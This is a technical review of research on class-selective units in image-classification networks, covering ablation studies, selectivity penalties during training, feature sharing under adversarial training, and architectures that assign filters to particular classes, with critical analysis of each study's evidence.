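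Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. Most of this small drop must have come from other classes, because ski resorts are only one class in 365 and misclassifying all of them would account for at most 0.27 of the 0.7 points. Bau and colleagues found similar results when they listed 20 units for every class. Those lists have 7,300 entries in total and the layer has 512 units, so the average unit is on about 14 lists.

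They also found that the units most clearly matching a nameable concept mattered to many classes. Units that mattered to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. A unit with an obvious label such as "snow" is therefore a likely candidate for a shared feature.

### Removing a unit can help other classes

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed units one at a time from an AlexNet and a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Simpson's paradox from mixing layers can't explain this, since these units are all in one layer.

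Removing some of the selective units even reduced the network's loss. The researchers examined the 597 units in that layer that were more selective than the median and whose removal reduced total loss. Removing one of these units typically raised loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the others. The lower loss on other classes was expected given how the units were chosen, but the increase on the preferred class is more informative because it shows that units that look harmful overall can still help their own class.

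Removing single units had tiny effects. In the paper's example, removing a selective unit reduced the loss by about 0.05%. The tests used only the five pictures per class that the networks handled best, so ordinary pictures might give a different result. In tests that kept different mixtures of units, the network did best with both selective and non-selective ones.

These gains occur because classes compete. In the bus example, the row of windows lowers the car's score, so removing it raises that score, and some cars that the network had mistaken for buses may then be classified correctly. But if the classes also include a tram that relies on the row, the tram's score falls. Averaging over all the other classes can hide these changes, because one class's gain cancels another's loss. In the tiny MNIST network, removing unit 3 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, while overall accuracy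 fell by 25.4 points.

### Changing a unit and drawing the result

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, raised and lowered the activations of single units instead of removing the units, and rendered the results as pictures. They worked with the units that feed the class scores of a ResNet-50. They started with a picture from StyleGAN-XL, an image generator, and recorded these units' activations for it. Then they changed one activation and used a previously fitted linear map to convert the full set of activations into the generator's latent code. The generator produced a new picture from that code, and they gave this picture back to the classifier.

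The pictures show what a unit may represent, such as the length of a dog's snout, and the classifier's new answer shows whether the change matters. Wehrheim and colleagues tested every unit this way on five dog breeds and counted a unit as relevant to a breed if it changed the breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed and a few to several. One unit was relevant to the Chihuahua, Weimaraner, pug and schnauzer. No unit passed the threshold for the Border Collie.

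"Only one breed" here means one of five, and the other 995 ImageNet classes might use the same unit. The result also depends on the cut-off, since a unit that shifts the pug by 0.16 and the Chihuahua by 0.14 counts as relevant only to the pug. The new picture can change many activations when it goes back through the classifier, so the effect comes from the whole visual change and not necessarily from the unit the researchers altered. All the pictures were generated, and the researchers say the method isn't yet ready for real photographs.

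### Redundancy and compensation

The network may still recognize the Border Collie after a change in any one unit because other units provide enough evidence. This is a general problem with testing units one at a time. Suppose a network has two identical wheel units and the next layer uses the higher of their two activations. Removing either unit changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both would eliminate the wheel feature.

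A selective unit can be dispensable, but a unit can also be essential without being selective. Amjad and colleagues describe two units that are each on for half the pictures, where the class is "A" if exactly one of them is on and "B" otherwise. Each unit is equally active for both classes, so its selectivity is 0, but fixing either one at zero reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Trained networks do contain units that can make up for the loss of others. In one 500-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy the network's ability to classify, even though 100 of those units were enough for full performance. In the tiny MNIST network, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the total from removing each alone.

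How well a network compensates for a missing unit depends on how it was trained. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to spread information across units. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, removing any one unit from that layer caused a much smaller drop in accuracy on the class that unit affected most. Removing a unit from the layer before caused a larger drop than it had without dropout. Both networks used the same classes and pictures, so a small drop after removal can reflect the training method as much as anything about the class.

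Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, tried to account for backups by measuring a unit's effect in many partly dismantled versions of the network. Imagine starting with every unit off and switching them on in a random order. If $V(S)$ is the accuracy with the set of units $S$ switched on, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of units that came on before $i$, and the average is over all orders. Of two identical wheel units, whichever comes on first gets the credit, so each ends up with half. Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated it from samples.

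They applied the method to the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet. To find filters specific to a class, they first excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their value for that class. After they removed the top 20 for "carousel", the network recognised only 8% of carousels. For each of the four classes they present, removing the top 40 greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy largely unchanged.

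This method handles redundancy much better than removing one unit at a time, but it still doesn't show that the filters serve only one class. The exclusion step drops filters that a great many classes need, but it can keep a filter that serves four or five. Removing such a filter would barely change overall accuracy, since losing all accuracy on ten ImageNet classes lowers the overall figure by at most 1 percentage point. One of the top filters for "dumbbell" responds to people with visible arms, who presumably appear in images of many other classes.

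A network can also compensate for removed parts through further training. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from a layer of a VGG-19 and found that brief retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the layer's filters gone. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ran a similar test on individual weights, which are much smaller parts than units. Retraining could make up for the loss of most weights, and the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Recovery after retraining shows that a network can learn to do without a part, but the network may still have been using that part before it was removed.

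### A better score

A score for class-specificity should subtract the damage to other classes from the damage to the target. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, proposed a score with the same form as the class selectivity index, but with changes in accuracy in place of mean responses. It uses the largest change for any class and the average change for all the others. It also has the same weakness as the index, because averaging over hundreds of classes hides the damage to the one or two that share the unit.

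The bed unit shows how much this matters. A fall of 0.2 points in overall accuracy is a net loss of about 73 points summed over 365 classes. Taking away the 23 points for "youth hostel" leaves an average loss of 0.14 points for each of the others. Compare it with an imaginary unit that costs "youth hostel" 23 points and harms nothing else:

| Score | Bed unit | Imaginary unit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class drop | 23 | 23 |
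| Meyes and colleagues' index | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Target minus average of the others | 22.9 | 23 |
| Target minus worst-hit other class | 8 at most | 23 |

Only the last row separates the two clearly. The score in that row is the target class's drop minus the largest drop among the other classes, $d_c - \max_{j \neq c} d_j$.

Researchers should compare that score with scores for random units from the same layer, or for random sets of the same size when they remove several units at once. If they pick the target because it lost the most, the score can't be negative, even if the unit has no special effect on that target. So they should choose the target on one set of pictures and measure the damage on another. Bau and colleagues took a similar precaution by ranking units on training pictures and testing their removal on new ones.

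The random units also need to be removed in the same way as the chosen ones. Ghorbani and Zou replaced a filter's output with its average instead of zero, to keep the signal to later layers at its usual level. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero, while Amjad and colleagues found that it did slightly less in a few cases.

A high score can show that no other class depends heavily on the removed unit alone. Other classes may still use that unit, because removing it does not hurt a class that can rely on other units instead.

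## Changing selectivity during training

Removing a unit from a trained network can show how much the network relies on that unit, but not whether the network had to develop selective units, because the other units learned alongside the one removed. Leavitt and Morcos made this objection in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They instead changed the selectivity of all the units during training, which also avoids the problem of backup units.

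### A penalty on selectivity

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. For a single picture, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the mean class selectivity index of the network's units. The researchers averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that deep layers, which have more units, wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify. With a negative $\alpha$, selective units add to the loss, so training makes the units less selective. A positive $\alpha$ does the opposite. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting.

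They lowered selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and in two networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Mean index, no penalty | Mean index, with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
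| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

In the ResNet18, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at the best setting. It dropped below its normal level only when the mean index fell below about 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the early layers. Penalizing only the last three layers raised accuracy by less than half a point on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-10.

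Even without the penalty, these networks were far from having one unit per class. A unit that responds equally to 97 of 200 classes, and not at all to the others, has an index of 0.35. A unit that responds in the same way to 128 classes has an index of 0.22. Real units respond less evenly, but the Tiny ImageNet experiment still mostly compares units shared by many classes with units shared by even more.

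Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting tested. The ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Leavitt and Morcos checked two trivial explanations for the drop. In the ResNet20, raising selectivity left many units "dead", so that they never activated. A different activation function made these units active again, but accuracy hardly recovered. Units can also get a high index by activating very rarely, but at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, most of the ResNet20's units still responded to over 80% of pictures.

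The extra term rewards selectivity but doesn't assign units to classes, so a hundred units could all become selective for buses. Designs that tie particular filters to particular classes may therefore not show the same drop in accuracy.

### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up anything. Suppose a layer has a car unit and a bus unit, each of which responds with 1 to its own class and 0 to the other. Training could replace them with two mixed units:

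- p = 0.6 × car + 0.4 × bus
- q = 0.4 × car + 0.6 × bus

With only these two classes, each unit's index falls from 1 to 0.2. But the next layer can still recover the old car unit by computing 3p − 2q and the old bus unit by computing 3q − 2p.

Leavitt and Morcos looked for this kind of hiding in two ways. They first compared layers by canonical correlation analysis, which matches combinations of units in one network with combinations in another. The distance between two layers is zero if one layer's activations are just a remixed version of the other's, as in the example. Two networks trained with the same penalty still differ because of their random starting points, so the researchers used the distance between them as a baseline. The distance between penalized and ordinary networks exceeded this baseline at every setting except the weakest in the ResNet18, so at those settings the penalty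 had done more than remix the units. The distance doesn't identify what changed, though. It would also increase if a network had stopped representing the lighting in a picture.

The second check addresses the question more directly. For each layer, they searched for the set of combinations of units with the highest selectivity, requiring the combinations to be at right angles to each other and equal in number to the layer's units. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single units.

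This is good evidence about the average combination but weaker evidence about a few special ones. In a layer of 512 units, raising the index of ten combinations from 0.3 to 1 increases the average by only 0.014. The search would also miss a full set of class directions that aren't at right angles, such as 3p − 2q and 3q − 2p. A search by gradual improvement can stop before it reaches the true maximum, so the result may not be the upper bound that Leavitt and Morcos call it.

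The penalty hardly changed the result of the search in the last two convolutional layers. That makes sense, because the final layer computes each class score as a combination of units, and an accurate network needs combinations that separate the classes. Such a combination can still include shared features, as the bus score in the earlier example includes the wheel.

### Selective units early in training

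In a summary of this work, Meta AI (2020) asked why networks learn selectivity if they can do well without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer by tracking how selectivity changed in ResNet-50s from one epoch (one pass through the ImageNet training pictures) to the next. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

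They also removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups of layers, this did more damage in early epochs than in later ones; in the second group the pattern was less clear. In these groups, removing random units did more damage at every stage, so selective units were less important than average even early in training. Removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones only in the last group.

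Next, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups at a strength of $\alpha = -20$, and varied when it started and stopped:

- When the penalty was on from the start, accuracy was much lower and hadn't recovered after 60 epochs.
- When it started after the first epoch, accuracy was close to normal.
- When it was on for only the first four epochs, accuracy recovered by about epoch 20.

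Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is necessary for successful training. That conclusion is too strong, at least for the first four epochs, because in the last result a network that had missed the early peak still caught up. The three results fit the weaker claim that the network needs some period without the penalty, at the start or later.

The penalty may also have been too large for an untrained network. If the mean index is 0.3, a strength of 20 adds 6 to the loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of 6.9, so the penalty could be almost as large as the classification loss at the start. At a strength of 1, starting the penalty early made little difference. A useful control would be an equally large penalty on a property unrelated to class, applied over the same epochs.

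Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity appears so early because an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer. Its early and late layers represent images in similar ways at first, so a crude class detector in an early layer can still be useful at the output. As training continues, the layers become less alike and such detectors become less useful. They measured the similarity between layers but present the rest of this explanation as speculation.

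### Shared features in adversarial training

The selectivity penalty changes how many classes a unit responds to, but the index doesn't show which classes those are. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured feature sharing between pairs of classes. They studied adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples, pictures with small changes designed to fool it. The method creates these examples throughout training. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on altered test pictures, usually peaks and then falls, even as the network keeps improving on its training pictures. This decline is called robust overfitting.

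Wei and colleagues call a feature "cross-class" if several classes share it and "class-specific" if it is exclusive to one. To measure sharing, they split each class score into contributions from the last layer's units. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight for that class. They averaged these contributions over the altered test pictures of each class to get one list of numbers per class, then compared the lists by cosine similarity.

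In the bus example, the wheel, row and feather contribute (2, 0, 0) to the car score when the image is a car without a row of windows. They contribute (2, 2, 0) to the bus score when it is a bus. The cosine between these lists is 0.71. A bird's list is (0, 0, 2), so its cosine with either vehicle's list is 0.

Their overall measure, Class Attribution Similarity or CAS, is the sum of all the positive cosines between different classes. It counts each pair twice, so with ten classes the maximum is 90. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the attack size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255:

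| Attack size | Epoch 10: CAS, robust accuracy | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.7, 36.9% | 25.6, 47.8% | 9.0, 42.5% |
| 12 | 15.6, 29.8% | 18.9, 38.7% | 8.7, 34.1% |
| 16 | 14.4, 23.8% | 17.5, 31.3% | 8.4, 28.1% |

In each row, CAS rises until the network is most robust and then falls by more than half. Wei and colleagues found a similar fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer. With an attack size of 2, which causes little robust overfitting, CAS did not fall significantly.

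They attribute the fall to the training labels. When the label is only "truck", training penalizes any evidence for "automobile", including wheels. Early in training, relying on wheels still reduces the loss because they rule out birds and frogs. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only trucks have, although wheels would still help it classify new pictures. If they are right, softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, should preserve sharing. When another trained network supplied such labels, CAS was about the same at the best and last epochs.

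The pattern is consistent, but the evidence that sharing causes robustness is weaker. Wei and colleagues changed the attack and the labels but did not change sharing directly. At an attack size of 8, the network had a much higher CAS at epoch 10 than at the last epoch but was less robust, so more sharing doesn't always go with more robustness. In their main experiment, the network was most robust at epoch 108, shortly after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, which could have affected both CAS and robustness.

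CAS also measures overlap between units in a single layer. A polysemantic unit that detects wheels for trucks and faces for dogs raises CAS even though the two classes share no feature. Conversely, in the neural collapse example, CAS would be 0 although both classes depend on the wheel. The fall in CAS may therefore mean that the classes separated in the last layer while the network kept using the same wheel detector.

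### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues also analysed a simplified classifier to show why adversarial training would discard shared features. The classifier has three classes, with one exclusive feature per class and one shared feature per pair of classes. A feature is 0 in any class that lacks it and is otherwise normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each class score is $w_1$ times the class's exclusive feature plus $w_2$ times the sum of its two shared features.

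An attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Training minimizes the average of the strongest rival's score minus the true class's score, plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to keep the weights small. For $\varepsilon$ below $\mu/2$, the best weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

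The two weights differ only by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. A picture has two shared features, and each also raises the score of one rival. Only the smaller feature helps the true class against the rival that benefits from the larger one. The smaller of two such values is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below the mean.

With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weak attack of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives weights of 0.8 for exclusive features and 0.52 for shared ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the weights are 0.2 and 0, so the classifier does not use shared features.

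Wei and colleagues then prove that increasing $w_2$, up to the value of $w_1$, makes the true class more likely to outscore any one given rival. They take this to mean that discarding shared features harms robustness. But the classifier is right only if the true class beats both rivals at once, and that can give the opposite result:

| Chance that the true class wins | $w_2 = 0$ | $w_2 = w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
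| weak attack (0.1), against both rivals | 95% | 98% |
| strong attack (0.4), against one given rival | 66% | 71% |
| strong attack (0.4), against both rivals | 66% | 57% |

Training keeps shared features under the weak attack, where they help. Under the strong attack, training removes them, and putting them back makes the classifier less accurate. The model therefore explains why shared features are lost first, but it doesn't show that losing them causes robust overfitting.

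### Selectivity and sharing can rise together

Leavitt and Morcos used their penalty again in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). According to Meta AI's summary, networks with lower selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This seems to conflict with the results of Wei and colleagues, whose most robust networks had the most feature sharing between classes.

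The two results are compatible because the measures differ. If every unit in a ten-class network responded equally to exactly two classes, the mean index would be 0.80, far above the 0.22 of an ordinary ResNet20, even though pairs of classes would still share units. A network could become more selective if its units stopped responding to classes that have little to do with their patterns, while a wheel unit still responded to both "automobile" and "truck". These experiments can't confirm whether this happened, because neither group reports both measures for the same networks.

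### Larger networks

The penalty experiments used only convolutional networks, and the transformer in the adversarial study was small. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which have closely matching activations in independently trained models. Models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons.

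Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in one family of these models by showing GPT-5.4, a language model, the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asking whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature. In larger models, more of the Rosetta Neurons passed this test and fewer of the other neurons did. An average over all neurons, like the one in Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, could hide these opposite trends.

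Dravid and colleagues compared trained models without changing selectivity during training, so their results can't show whether large transformers need selective neurons. Their test also looks for patterns rather than classes, so a neuron that responds to a pattern shared by several classes, such as wheels, would pass it.

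## Networks built so that each filter serves one class

Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity without deciding which class each unit should serve. Other researchers build that decision into training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tied each filter in a late layer to one object part, without needing part labels. But a filter for wheels can still serve several classes. Liang and colleagues tied filters to classes instead. They consider filter-class entanglement, the many-to-many relation between filters and classes, to be one of the main obstacles to understanding a network.

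### The class-specific gate

Their method adds a table of numbers, called the gate, after the last convolutional layer. The gate has one row per class and one column per filter. An entry of 1 lets a filter's activations through for that class, an entry of 0 blocks them, and anything in between weakens them.

During training, a picture can take either of two paths. In the ordinary path, the final layer receives the activations of every filter. In the gated path, the picture's true label selects a row of the gate, and the network multiplies each filter's activation map by that filter's entry. Both paths use the same filters and the same final layer. The loss for a picture of class $y$ has three parts:

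$$L = -\log p_y - \lambda_1 \log p^G_y + \lambda_2\, d\Big(\sum G,\; g\Big)$$

Here $p_y$ and $p^G_y$ are the probabilities that the ordinary path and the gated path assign to the correct class. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which is zero until the sum of the gate's entries exceeds a chosen limit $g$, and then grows. Setting every entry of the gate to zero would also avoid the penalty, so after each update the researchers rescale every column to make its largest entry 1, which ensures that each filter serves at least one class.

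In the bus example, suppose the gate assigns the wheel and window-row filters to the bus and the feather filter to the bird. Cars have wheels too, but the gate blocks the wheel filter for them, so a car picture produces no activations in the gated path. Every class then scores 0, and the scores can't distinguish the classes. Training can fix this by letting the wheel filter through for cars as well, but that adds 1 to the sum of the entries and may incur the penalty. It can also retrain another filter to respond only to cars, which leaves the sum unchanged.

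Because the gate blocks most filters, the gated path gives a much weaker training signal than the ordinary path. The researchers therefore alternated between the paths instead of combining them in every step. On CIFAR-10, they used the gated path in one epoch out of three. They removed the gate after training, so the finished network classifies new pictures in the ordinary way and doesn't need their labels.

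Across 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each class typically had about six of the last layer's 64 filters to itself, and about four filters served several classes.

### Accuracy and the mutual-information score

To measure how class-specific the filters were, Liang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each filter's average activation and whether the picture belongs to a given class. They took the highest value over all classes for each filter, then averaged over the $K$ filters:

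$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_c\, I(a_k;\, y = c)$$

| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, gated | Score, ordinary | Score, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 67.8% | 0.551 | 0.626 |

The paper concludes that the gate makes filters more class-specific without reducing accuracy. That holds on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the gate lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

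The score is also weak evidence that a filter serves only one class. With ten equally common classes, a filter that responds to every picture of one class and to nothing else scores 0.33. One that responds to every picture of two classes and to nothing else scores 0.19, which is above the gated network's average of 0.16. A filter can therefore score fairly high if it responds to only one class but inconsistently, or if it responds reliably to more than one.

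The published ImageNet scores are about 70 to 80 times the highest possible score, which is about 0.008. The maximum is this low because, with 1,000 classes, a picture rarely belongs to any given class, which leaves little uncertainty for a filter to remove. The published scores therefore can't come from the formula applied to all 1,000 classes, so they are no evidence about ImageNet.

The gate's entries added up to about 1.6 per filter, or about 820 across the layer's 512 filters. Divided among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is less than one fully open filter per class. With only 512 filters in this layer, the network can't give every class a filter of its own.

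### Removing one class's filters

Liang and colleagues then tested whether recognising a class depends on its filters. In the gated CIFAR-10 network, they removed every filter with a gate entry above 0.5 for "plane". In an ordinary network, they removed the 10% of filters with the highest average activation on planes. For each network, they made a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true class. The gated network no longer recognised planes, while the ordinary one still did. Removing the filters of two classes at once had a similar effect.

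This comparison favours the gate. Training made the plane filters sufficient for recognising planes, so the gate's entries are a good guide to which filters the network uses. Average activation only identifies filters that respond to planes, whether or not the network uses them. When Zhou and colleagues chose units in ordinary networks by how much damage removing them caused, removing ten was enough to lower a class's accuracy by more than 40 points.

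The researchers also looked at the filters' weights, after fixing the gate by hand to give each class six filters of its own and leave four for all classes. The weights of filters for different classes were almost uncorrelated, but the classes could still rely on the same features. In the neural collapse example, the bus unit computes wheel + row − 1 and the car unit computes wheel − row. Their weights on the wheel and the row, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are exactly at right angles, yet both units depend on the wheel.

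The gate acts on one layer, and classes can still share features in the layers below it. In an experiment with six kinds of animal, Liang and colleagues started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and froze its early layers. The class-specific filters in that network therefore used features learned in training on 1,000 classes.

### One cluster of filters per class

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *PICNN* that letting the true label choose the filters can reveal the class. Suppose filters A and B both output 1 for every picture, and the gate opens only A for buses and only B for cars. The gated path can then classify every bus and car correctly from which filter is open, without using anything in the picture. When Guo and colleagues used the true label in their own method, the gated path's loss quickly fell to zero.

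PICNN groups the filters of a late layer into one cluster per class. It learns a table of probabilities with one row per class. For each picture, the network uses one row, keeping each filter with the probability given there and blocking it otherwise. To avoid the leak, the network chooses the row by first classifying the picture with all its filters, then drawing a class at random according to the resulting probabilities.

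This weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Late in training, the first answer is nearly always right on the training images, so the choice of filters reveals the label again.

The researchers measured accuracy with all the filters, with only one class's cluster, and with everything except that cluster. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is a version that uses Gumbel-Softmax, another way of sampling the clusters:

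| Network | All filters | Only the cluster | Without the cluster | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random clusters | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |
| PICNN, Gumbel-Softmax | 95.0% | 94.6% | 91.0% | 0.240 |

The last two rows differ mainly in one column. In both networks, a class's cluster is enough to recognise the class, and the mutual-information scores are nearly equal. However, the cluster is necessary only in the standard network. In the other, the remaining filters hold enough information to do almost as well. Measuring only sufficiency and mutual information would therefore make the two networks look equally class-specific.

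The ordinary network is a weak control because its clusters are random. Removing random filters rarely does much damage, so the 95.0% was predictable. A stronger comparison would remove the filters that contribute most to the ordinary network's accuracy on each class.

A further control would be to open the wrong cluster, for example the car filters for a picture of a bus. If those filters are exclusive to cars, they should hardly respond, and the network should have little evidence for any class. If it still classifies the bus as a car with high confidence, the choice of filters is determining the result. This matters because the network's first prediction selects the cluster in PICNN's second path, so the 94.8% may partly reflect that prediction.

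On some other data, accuracy also depends less on PICNN's clusters. With EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, accuracy on six kinds of animal fell only from 94.0% to 87.3% when the researchers removed the cluster. PICNN also reduces accuracy more as the number of classes rises. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 61.9% to 55.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

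Guo and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with Liang and colleagues' gate. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was only 83.0%, and its mutual-information score was 0.132, below the ordinary network's 0.191. Liang and colleagues had found the opposite on both measures. This suggests that the gate's benefits depend on the set-up. It isn't a failed replication, because the networks and training settings differed, and researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

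### A block of coordinates for each class

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) give each class a fixed set of five output channels, or slots, before training starts. With 200 classes, there are 1,000 slots.

A small added layer computes every slot's value at each position in the image. At each position, a softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, so if a patch strongly activates one slot, the others get small shares. The network then takes each slot's highest share anywhere in the image and scales the resulting vector to length 1, giving $z$.

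Each class also has a fixed target, or anchor, with $1/\sqrt{5}$ in its own five slots and 0 everywhere else, so the anchors of different classes are at right angles. The network predicts the class whose anchor is nearest to $z$, which is the class whose five slots have the largest sum. If the part of $z$ in a class's slots has a fixed length, its similarity to the anchor is $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times as large when it is spread evenly over the five slots as when it is all in one. This encourages the network to find five kinds of evidence for a class.

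Competition between slots makes them peak at different positions. On CUB-2011, the researchers measured how often a class's five slots peaked at the same position, on a scale where 0% means five different positions and 100% means a single one. The average was 2% with the competition and 77% without it.

OPAL doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Carretero and colleagues tried it on nine convolutional networks and five image collections (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers). It matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of the 45 combinations, with an average gain of 2.9 points, and the largest loss was one point.

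Some of the largest gains are over weak baselines, though. The ordinary ResNet-50 in this study scored 72.6% on CUB-2011, and OPAL raised that to 80.8%. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues got 86.6% on the same dataset from an ordinary ResNet-50 with different starting weights and longer training. A design may improve a poorly trained network without improving a well-trained one. The gains with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, are smaller but more convincing. On CUB-2011, for example, its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6%.

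Orthogonal slots also don't guarantee exclusive features. A "bus wheel" slot and a "car wheel" slot can both take their input from one wheel detector in the layer below. If the two slots have equal values at a wheel, they get equal shares, and the wheel isn't evidence for one class over the other. The competition therefore rewards differences between bus wheels and car wheels, but it doesn't remove the shared detector. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that having no shared slots can be restrictive when several classes have the same attributes, and they plan to try controlled sharing.

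### The class-detector objection

The objection that many of PIP-Net's features just detect a class applies to any design that gives each filter a single class. The bus unit that computes wheel + row − 1 responds only to buses, but an explanation based on it amounts to "this is a bus because it looks like a bus". The layer below contains the useful information that buses have wheels and a row of windows.

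In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much of a feature's total activation comes from the class that activates it most. For PIP-Net, the average was 24% on birds and 37% on cars, and some features got 99% of their activation from one class. For their own design, QPM, the average was 3% on birds and 4% on cars.

QPM prevents class detectors by having far fewer features than classes. It starts from an ordinary trained network and selects 50 of its 2,048 features, with five for each class. The selection maximises

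$$\sum_{c,d} A_{c,d}\, W_{c,d}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} R_{d,d'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

Here $s_d$ is 1 if the selection includes feature $d$, and $W_{c,d}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. $A_{c,d}$ is the correlation between the feature's activation and the class label, so the first sum favours informative features. The second sum penalises pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that respond to a small area of the image. The researchers then fix the assignments and train the network further, so that each feature adapts to all the classes that use it. A class's score is the sum of its five features.

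Classes in QPM can be compared because they share features. The bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird share four features and differ in one, which responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Human annotators also marked the red eye as the difference. For the 25 pairs of birds most similar according to such annotations, QPM's class representations captured 48% of the similarity, compared with 34% for an ordinary network and 7% for PIP-Net. OPAL's anchors would score 0% on this measure because every pair of anchors is at right angles, however similar the birds are.

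The shared design also makes some errors predictable. Only the head feature separates Dobermans from Rottweilers, so when a Doberman's head was hidden, QPM misclassified the dog as a Rottweiler.

### Splitting shared features into concepts

Sharing features has its own problem, because a QPM feature must activate for every class that uses it but need not do so for the same reason each time. In the MonoQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues explain that such a feature could learn a separate detector for each of its classes and activate whenever any of those detectors does. Even if it learns patterns that the classes share, it may still combine several unrelated ones. For example, the cowbirds' red-eye feature tracks the red eye among similar birds, but among all 200 classes it also responds to other things.

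MonoQPM splits these features without retraining the network. For each feature, it takes the correctly classified training pictures from the classes that use the feature and records how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active. It reduces this record to one number per picture, chosen to separate the classes as well as possible, then clusters the numbers and treats each cluster as one concept. Each class keeps only the concepts that appear in its own pictures, so when a feature activates for a bird's eye, it no longer adds to the score of a class that uses that feature for something else.

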